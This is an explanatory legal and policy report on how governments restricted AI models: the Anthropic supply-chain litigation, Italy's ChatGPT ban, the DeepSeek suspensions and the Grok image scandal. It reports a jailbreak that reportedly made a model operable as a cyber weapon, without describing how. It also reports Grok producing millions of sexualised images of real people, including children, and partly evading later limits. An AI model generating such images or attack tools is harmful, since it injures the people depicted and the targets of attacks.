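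Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor as a risk if it disliked the contractor's lawful restrictions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) gives the plausible example of an online software provider, which might count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

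Henderson has the stronger argument. Nearly every frontier model has trained refusals, so on the majority's reading nearly every developer "manipulates" its product. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed limits, which were contract terms. The majority's case therefore depends on predicting that Anthropic would train such limits into a later version, and the Pentagon could test for them before installing that version.

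Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts under section 4713, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the related agency actions. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

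Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

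### What each power could do to a public model

A supply chain designation controls what the government and its contractors buy. Officials would need some other power to change or remove a model that the public uses. Apart from export controls, the main candidates are the Defense Production Act, emergency economic powers, a 2019 executive order on foreign technology, and consumer protection law.

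| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Court review | Fix or withdrawal of a public model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | An order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | The President, who delegates to departments | Priority orders and allocation of supplies; fines or prison for wilful refusal | Ordinary federal courts, usually deferential | Neither directly; allocation could reduce public access |
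| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an unusual threat, largely from abroad | The President, usually through Treasury or Commerce | Bans or licences for dealings with a foreign interest | Federal courts, which rarely question the emergency itself | Could end some foreign access; a fix only as a licence condition |
| 2019 order on technology supply chains | Technology tied to a foreign adversary poses an undue or unacceptable risk | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting other agencies | A ban, or agreed measures to reduce the risk | Federal courts | Either, for a Chinese or Russian model; neither for a purely American one |
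| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The Defense Secretary | Exclusion from contracts for such systems | Federal district court | Neither |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product | The head of the purchasing agency | Exclusion from that agency's contracts | D.C. Circuit | Neither |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | An unfair or deceptive business practice | The Commission, by vote | Orders to change a practice or delete data and models | Appeals court, or the trial judge if the Commission sues | Either, but usually slowly |

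Under the Defense Production Act, the government can place a priority order that a company must accept and fill before its other orders. The regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or one from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two limits, and the Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract. Neither argument is obviously right, and the question was left unresolved because Hegseth decided not to use the Act.

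For a model on general release, a priority order would give the government better access without taking the model from anyone else. Allocation goes further because officials can direct a company to stop making something or to use its facilities for another purpose. They could perhaps make a developer move servers from public to military use. But to control general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market. Computing power might meet this test. A model is less likely to, because its developer can copy it and a jailbreak does not make it scarce.

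The government could more easily use the Defense Production Act to gather evidence for a withdrawal than to order one. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

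The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, lets the President prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. A foreign customer's subscription might count as such property, but the Act would be much harder to apply to an American using Fable 5 at home. Even for foreign users, the government would have to overcome the Act's exception for "informational materials", which Legion invoked over the June order. However, the exception does not cover some materials that export law already controls.

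The nearest precedent is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that Trump tried to ban under the Act in 2020. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions, partly because users exchanged films, photographs and other exempt material through the app. Congress later passed a separate statute to force a sale or a ban. A model's answers are also mostly text and images, so a court might well apply the exception to them. The government could respond that TikTok carried other people's speech, while a model writes its own answers, some of which are working tools for an attack. That argument would be stronger for blocking exploit code than for blocking ordinary conversation.

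Trump's May 2019 order on information technology supply chains, Executive Order 13873, draws on the same Act. It covers technology from companies that a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used the order to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling to new US customers after 20 July and from updating existing copies after 29 September. People who already had the software could keep using it.

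The order is a poor basis for action against Claude or GPT-5.6, but it fits a Chinese product such as DeepSeek. The order covers technology that such a company developed as well as technology it supplies, so Commerce might even be able to stop US cloud companies from hosting DeepSeek's open weights. Copies on private computers would keep running, as Kaspersky's software did. DeepSeek could also invoke the informational-materials exception in the law behind the order, because a President cannot use an executive order to escape that law's limits.

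### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices that have no foreign connection or military purpose. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

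The FTC has already made companies delete models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled users about when it applied facial recognition and whether it deleted the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models it developed with them. Rite Aid's case is closer to a safety recall. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and in December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using such technology for five years and to delete the images and the models built from them.

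These orders go further than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, because a company that has deleted a model cannot switch it back on. But both companies settled, so no judge had to decide in a contested case whether the FTC could require deletion. The process is also slow. Rite Aid used its system from 2012 to 2020, and the order came more than three years later. The FTC can seek a quicker injunction, but it must persuade a judge to grant one.

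A jailbreak would not automatically break this law. A deception claim would be strongest against a developer that advertised safeguards it knew did not work, but Anthropic said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. An unfairness claim could cover a model that helps criminals attack consumers, but the FTC would have to show likely injury and weigh it against the model's benefits. Amazon's finding would have made a weak case because, by Anthropic's account, it revealed nothing that weaker models could not produce.

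The Commission has also become more cautious about restricting AI. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. An inquiry can lead to a complaint, but it does not require a company to change or withdraw anything.

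### Whether the dispute taints the June order

The government's treatment of Anthropic in February and March gave the company's supporters reason to distrust the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that, from the company's perspective, the order looked at worst like part of a "vindictive campaign". He noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order, saying it proved the Pentagon was right to have "kicked" Anthropic out "forever".

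The courts still disagree on whether the earlier measures were retaliation. Lin found that they were. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and acted the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was the cause, reasoning that the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety.

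Punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishment for speech, but Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) regards the insults from Trump and Hegseth as near-admissions that Anthropic's views were part of the motive. This is persuasive for the order to all agencies and the ban on dealings with contractors, because the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without either. It is less clear for the section 4713 designation, which mainly ended a contract relationship that had already broken down. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that only one had a retaliatory motive.

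The strongest argument against seeing the June order as punishment is that it had a separate technical trigger. Lutnick sent his letter a day after Amazon warned about the jailbreak, which Sacks said made the model operable as a "cyber weapon". Officials had also worked with Anthropic on its earlier Mythos model since April, which would be odd if they had simply been looking for ways to punish the company. They lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Two weeks after the order, they also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so they were not worried only about Anthropic. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but it had complied and had not yet released its model to the public.

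Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the June order, but the order is not entirely separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Lin's First Amendment ruling also covered Commerce, because some of its offices had removed Claude on the President's instruction. Bessent, who heard Amazon's warning in June, had announced in March that his department was dropping Anthropic.

Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic would have to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the June order. The government could still win by proving that it would have issued the same order anyway. On the public evidence, Anthropic would probably lose. Amazon's finding explains why officials acted when they did, and nothing published about Lutnick's letter suggests that it criticised the company's opinions. The finding explains less well why the order went so far and gave Anthropic so little time to respond,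 and the earlier hostility may have influenced both. The Pentagon lawsuit revealed Michael's memo and his email about being "very close", but no comparable record of the decision behind the June order has become public.

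## Data protection regulators: ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

European privacy regulators have a clearer power to stop a chatbot than any US agency, because a company can't run a chatbot without handling its users' personal data. Italy used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023, three years before the order against Fable 5, and Italians lost access for four weeks. Italy used it again in January 2025 against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and two weeks later South Korea got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads.

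### The power to stop processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person. The company needs a legal basis for the processing, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must also tell people what it does with their data. A company based outside the EU has to follow these rules if it offers a service, even a free one, to people in the EU.

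Each EU member state has an authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 58, the authority can order a company to bring its data processing into line with the law or impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A chatbot company can hardly serve the people covered by such a ban, because it processes their account details and whatever they type. A company that ignores the ban can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

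An authority normally investigates first, tells the company what it has allegedly done wrong, and hears its defence. Italy's authority, the Garante, also has an urgent procedure. Its four members usually decide together, but the president can act alone if there is no time to convene the others. His order lapses unless they ratify it at their next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The Garante had already stopped Replika, a companion chatbot, from processing Italians' data in February 2023.

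### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Press reports about the bug led the Garante to examine the service, and the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order on 30 March. The order (Garante, 2023) took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to respond, so OpenAI could defend itself only after the ban had started.

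Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, set out the four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to others whose data it had collected.
- It had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but it did not check ages, so younger children could receive unsuitable answers.

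The bug that prompted the inquiry is not among these grounds. The problems listed were not new, since ChatGPT had been public for four months. The order gives no reason why the matter was too urgent for the other members to meet, as Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, objected in a message quoted by Benedetto (2023). ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, which is a good reason to act but does not show that waiting a few days for a meeting would have done much harm. The other members ratified the order on 8 April.

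The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy but did not specify how. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, although he thought OpenAI was following all privacy laws. OpenAI only had to sort users by location, which is much easier to estimate than nationality, which Anthropic would have had to check in 2026.

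The block was narrower than the order, which also covered people whose data OpenAI had used for training. ChatGPT still ran in other countries with whatever it had learned about Italians, so a user in France could ask it about an Italian politician. Strict compliance might have meant retraining the model or withdrawing it worldwide. The Garante did not insist on either, and in its later decision on the fine it treated the violations as having ended with the emergency order.

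### Nine conditions and a return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and the two sides spoke by video two days later. On 11 April the authority published its terms in a formal decision, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

Under four of the seven requirements, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and show it to users before they registered or returned. It also had to give people separate tools for objecting to the use of their data, one for data from users' conversations and one for data from other sources. The fifth required OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training and to choose consent or legitimate interest instead. One of the other two required a tool for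 correcting false statements about people, or for deleting their data if correction was technically impossible. The other required an age check for new and returning users.

The last two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante, by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven demands, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. The company had published a new privacy policy, added forms for objecting and requesting deletion, and chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. Existing users only had to declare that they met these requirements. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*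 notes that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, so a ban in one country improved users' rights in others.

Some of the conditions were only loosely met. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, and a child could get past the age check by typing a different birthday. None of the reported changes altered what the model could do, so it could still make false statements about people, even though inaccuracy was one of the Garante's four grounds. The authority probably had little choice, because nobody knew how to stop a language model from doing this, and insisting on accuracy would have meant a permanent ban.

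### The fine and the court ruling

The inquiry continued after ChatGPT returned. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), announced that December, fined OpenAI €15 million, or about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for the failings in transparency, legal basis and age checks. Another €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the data breach, which had potentially affected 440 Italian users.

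The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the fine, penalised OpenAI's handling of the information campaign. OpenAI had counted a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and advertisements in two newspapers as the campaign, but had not agreed the content with the Garante beforehand. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The conditions had some force because the Garante could penalise OpenAI for missing one even after the service had returned, at least until OpenAI went to court.

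In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine in return for a guarantee covering the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose processing affects people in several member states deals mainly with the lead authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings that January but did not decide the case until November.

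The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before the Irish authority took over. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. She read the opinion to mean that a case moves to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before a final decision. She added that authority over a case should not depend on first deciding whether each violation was finished or continuing. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

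This is a sensible way to stop two regulators from punishing the same conduct, but it also lets a company move a pending case by opening an office elsewhere. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) emphasises that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The case concerned the fine, and the 2023 ban that had cut off Italian users never reached a court. OpenAI had 60 days to appeal against the ban but negotiated instead, and users regained access within 30 days.

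To stop ChatGPT now, the Garante would normally have to act through Ireland's data protection regulator, but Article 66 of the GDPR still lets it take urgent provisional measures of its own for up to three months. The 2023 ban was shorter than that, so the ruling limits the Garante's power to punish OpenAI more than its power to interrupt the service.

### What the ban did to Italian programmers

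Two teams of economists and management researchers used the ban as a natural experiment, since it removed ChatGPT from one country almost overnight. Both used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare changes among Italian users with changes among users in other European countries over the same days. This comparison measures the ban's effect if both groups would have changed in the same way without it.

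An early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), covered more than 8,000 users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. It defined output as releasing a finished version of some software, which only about 2.4% of users did on a given day. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

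*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaced it a year later, came to a different conclusion. It compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the four working days before the ban and the four after it, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. However, Italian users became less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or task. The probability of doing so on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

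Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, against an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days into the ban. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the increase in accepted changes remained statistically significant but the main increase in output did not. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they couldn't easily check, but accept that it may just have been distracting them.

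Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for novices over a longer period. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Less experienced developers had the largest losses. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

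| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024 paper) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before and after the ban began | 16 weeks |
| Overall effect on output | None significant | 6.4% lower |
| Less experienced users | Somewhat more output | Largest losses |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the period studied, since a few days can miss the effects on a cycle of designing, coding and testing. That is plausible, but a longer period also gives other differences between countries, such as public holidays, more time to affect the results. An average loss of 6.4% also looks large for a product only four months old. If a third of the Italian developers used ChatGPT, those users would have had to lose about 19% of their output to account for that average. The ban probably caused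 modest disruption, and its effect on beginners is unsettled.

Italians also looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that on the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, though the increase faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9% higher over the week. The searches don't show how many people got through, and many employers forbid such tools.

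Neither study could identify who had used ChatGPT before the ban. Programmers still had access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, so a withdrawal that left no close substitute could do much more damage. Neither study tried to estimate the value of the privacy Italians gained, so neither can show whether the ban's benefits outweighed its harms.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

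DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free chatbot app quickly topped download charts. On 28 January the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered an immediate limitation on processing Italians' data. Its press release was headed "The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek" (cited in Chiara 2025).

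DeepSeek's argument was weak, because it had offered its app to people in Italy and the GDPR covers free services. But a regulator has few ways to compel a company that has no office in the country and denies that the law applies, and DeepSeek's reply left little to negotiate. OpenAI also lacked a recognised EU establishment in March 2023, but it wanted to return and was willing to negotiate, and those talks led to the Garante's 2023 conditions.

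South Korea secured more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did by making a more limited request. Its Personal Information Protection Commission questioned DeepSeek at the end of January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to pause the app while it made improvements. App stores stopped offering the app to new users on the evening of 15 February. Existing users could keep using it, and the website stayed open, but the commission advised existing users not to enter personal information.

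In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek said it did this for security and to improve the service, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek had also added a way for users to opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, after an absence of about ten weeks.

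The Korean procedure falls between a request and an order. DeepSeek was free to reject the commission's recommendations, but under Korean law a company that accepts them is treated as having received a corrective order and must report how it has complied. The commission therefore obtained binding commitments from a foreign company without having to impose them.

Both regulators acted only on DeepSeek's own service. The company had also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use and modify them, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model on their cloud platforms. An Italian business could run R1 on its own servers throughout the dispute. This gap mattered little for privacy, since a business that runs its own copy sends no prompts to DeepSeek, but it would have been serious if the regulators had been worried about what R1 could do.

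### Where privacy law stops short

Italy's handling of ChatGPT was orderly compared with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The Garante published its grounds immediately. Twelve days later it published its conditions, with a deadline, and committed to suspending the ban once OpenAI met them. The Garante also explained in its order how to appeal. Anthropic had none of this in writing when it shut down Fable 5. But OpenAI had no more chance than Anthropic to answer the case against it before its users lost access, and in practice neither company got a court ruling on its shutdown while it lasted.

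The Garante could be this specific because privacy law lists what a company must do. Privacy law has no comparable list for a model that helps people break into computers. A developer could publish a compliant privacy notice, have a legal basis for all its training data and still release a model that writes working exploits. The Garante could also stop a harmless chatbot because it lacked a privacy notice.

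A regulator could apply the rules somewhat more broadly. In the ChatGPT order, the Italian regulator already applied them to the model's answers, treating false statements about people as inaccurate data and objecting to what children might read. The European Data Protection Board went further in a December 2024 opinion, saying that an authority may, in some circumstances, order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully on personal data. Such an order could in principle also apply to businesses that use downloaded weights. It would not apply to people running a copy for purely personal purposes, whom the GDPR exempts, or to anyone outside the regulation's territory.

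Even this power depends on how the developer obtained its data, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would have given the Garante no reason to act unless Anthropic had also mishandled personal data. The territorial limit is also a problem, because keeping Italians off the service can protect their data but would leave Italian companies exposed to an attacker in another country who still had access. Privacy law is much better suited to harmful output that is itself personal data, such as a faked sexual image of a real person.

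## Grok's image tool: many governments demand one fix

In the first days of 2026, users of the social media platform X got its chatbot, Grok, to make millions of sexualised images. Many were altered photographs of real people, and some showed children. Within weeks, three countries had blocked Grok, and authorities in India, the UK, the EU and California had demanded explanations or changes. They all wanted Grok to stop undressing people in images. xAI, which makes Grok and also owned X, could comply by restricting one feature, without withdrawing the model.

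### How many images Grok made

Users could ask Grok's account on X to edit a photo of a woman to show her in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. The editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, and its use rose sharply two days later, after Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

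The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to pick out images containing women and the other to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters also checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech, so it helps that the newspaper did its own count.

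The non-profit classed anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so neither figure is a count of illegal images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the non-profit did not examine the original photos or prompts, or whether the people shown had consented. A swimsuit picture that a user requested of herself would therefore count as sexualised.

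The group found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the finding by referring to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But even 19,000 is a very large number for 11 days, and the case for acting hardly depends on the exact figure.

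An earlier study by the research group AI Forensics had similar results. The study examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

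### What xAI changed

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images. A payment record also makes an abuser easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could still use the tool to digitally undress a stranger. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI and digital affairs, called the change a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026).

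X went further on 14 January, announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports. It also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

These limits only partly worked. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

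Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, wrote in October that xAI had restricted the separate Grok service "at that time", in January, to stop people making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. This more favourable account is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report of 22 January. xAI may have made the change in the last days of the month, or the restriction may have worked badly.

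Changing the tool also did not remove images already on X, which X's moderators had to take down separately. On 15 January, a day after the new limits, 29 of the 101 images of children in the non-profit's sample were still online.

Later restrictions depended on where the user was. By October, people with UK internet addresses could no longer use the separate Grok service's image tool to make, view or share pornography. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, had also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. A regional limit can help keep pornography from British children, although users can get around it with a virtual private network. It protects the people in the pictures much less, because someone in another country can still upload a photograph of a British woman.

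### The governments' demands

| Government | Power | Demand and deadline | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocking online services | Prevent misuse; block with no end date | Access restored on 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Restricting online services | Effective safeguards; block until X complied | Access restored by 1 February |
| India | Ending X's immunity for users' posts | Remove images and report within 72 hours | X removed posts and accounts |
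| United Kingdom | Fines, required changes, court-ordered blocking | Explain safeguards within four days | Investigation open |
| European Union | Fines, required changes, temporary measures | Keep documents until the end of 2026 | Investigation open |
| California | Lawsuit under state law | Stop at once; confirm steps within five days | xAI had announced its main limits two days earlier |

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The Philippines also blocked Grok, according to Geo News' *Indonesia lifts ban on Musk-owned Grok chatbot under strict conditions* (2026). By then X had restricted the tool to paying users, but this evidently had not satisfied these governments.

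The Indonesian ministry restored access after three weeks, when X promised improvements in writing. Mint's *Grok deepfake controversy* lists the measures X reported to the ministry: stronger technical protection, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and an incident response procedure. The list is vaguer than the nine conditions that Italy's data protection authority set for ChatGPT, and an outsider could not easily check whether X had taken the measures. The ministry planned to test them after Grok's return. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, said the ministry would suspend Grok again if it found further violations, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*.

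Malaysia and the Philippines also accepted X's assurances. Malaysia had probably already ended its block when Indonesia lifted its own. Mint reported that the Malaysian block was still in force then, but an Associated Press report in The Independent gives the Malaysian authorities' reasons for ending it.

India's IT ministry wrote to X on 2 January, demanding that it remove unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours. Indian law normally protects a platform from liability for what its users post, provided it takes certain precautions. The ministry warned that X, which hosts millions of posts a day, could lose this protection. The protection probably did not cover these images anyway, since X's own chatbot had made and posted them. Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised to obey Indian law.

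In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, demanding that it stop creating and distributing nonconsensual sexual images and sexual images of children. Such a letter is a warning that the attorney general may sue, and only a judge could have ordered xAI to comply. Bonta could rely on state laws against sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, so he did not need to stretch a law written for another purpose, as Lutnick arguably did with export controls.

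### The UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which require a platform, among other things, to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service, take appropriate steps to keep users from seeing the most serious illegal content, and remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it.

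Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must first gather evidence. If it thinks the company broke the law, it issues a provisional decision and lets the company respond before making a final one. Ofcom can then require specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom needs a court order to block a site in the UK. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make internet providers cut off the site, or to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with it. The court can make an interim order, but only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK. X was therefore much better protected from a sudden block in the UK than in Indonesia.

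Ofcom promised in January to treat the case as a matter of the highest priority, but by mid-October it had not issued even a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law. During the inquiry, Ofcom found that some accounts without verified ages could still see pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom closed that part of the investigation and continued with the parts on illegal content and the handling of complaints.

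Because the Act covers chatbots only in part, Ofcom could investigate images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service. It still got xAI to restrict that service by talking to the company. Ofcom had no power to order the January change, but xAI had good reason to cooperate with a regulator that could fine X.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

In early January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The order preserved evidence without changing what Grok could do. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

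The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, order temporary measures in urgent cases, and make a platform's promises binding.

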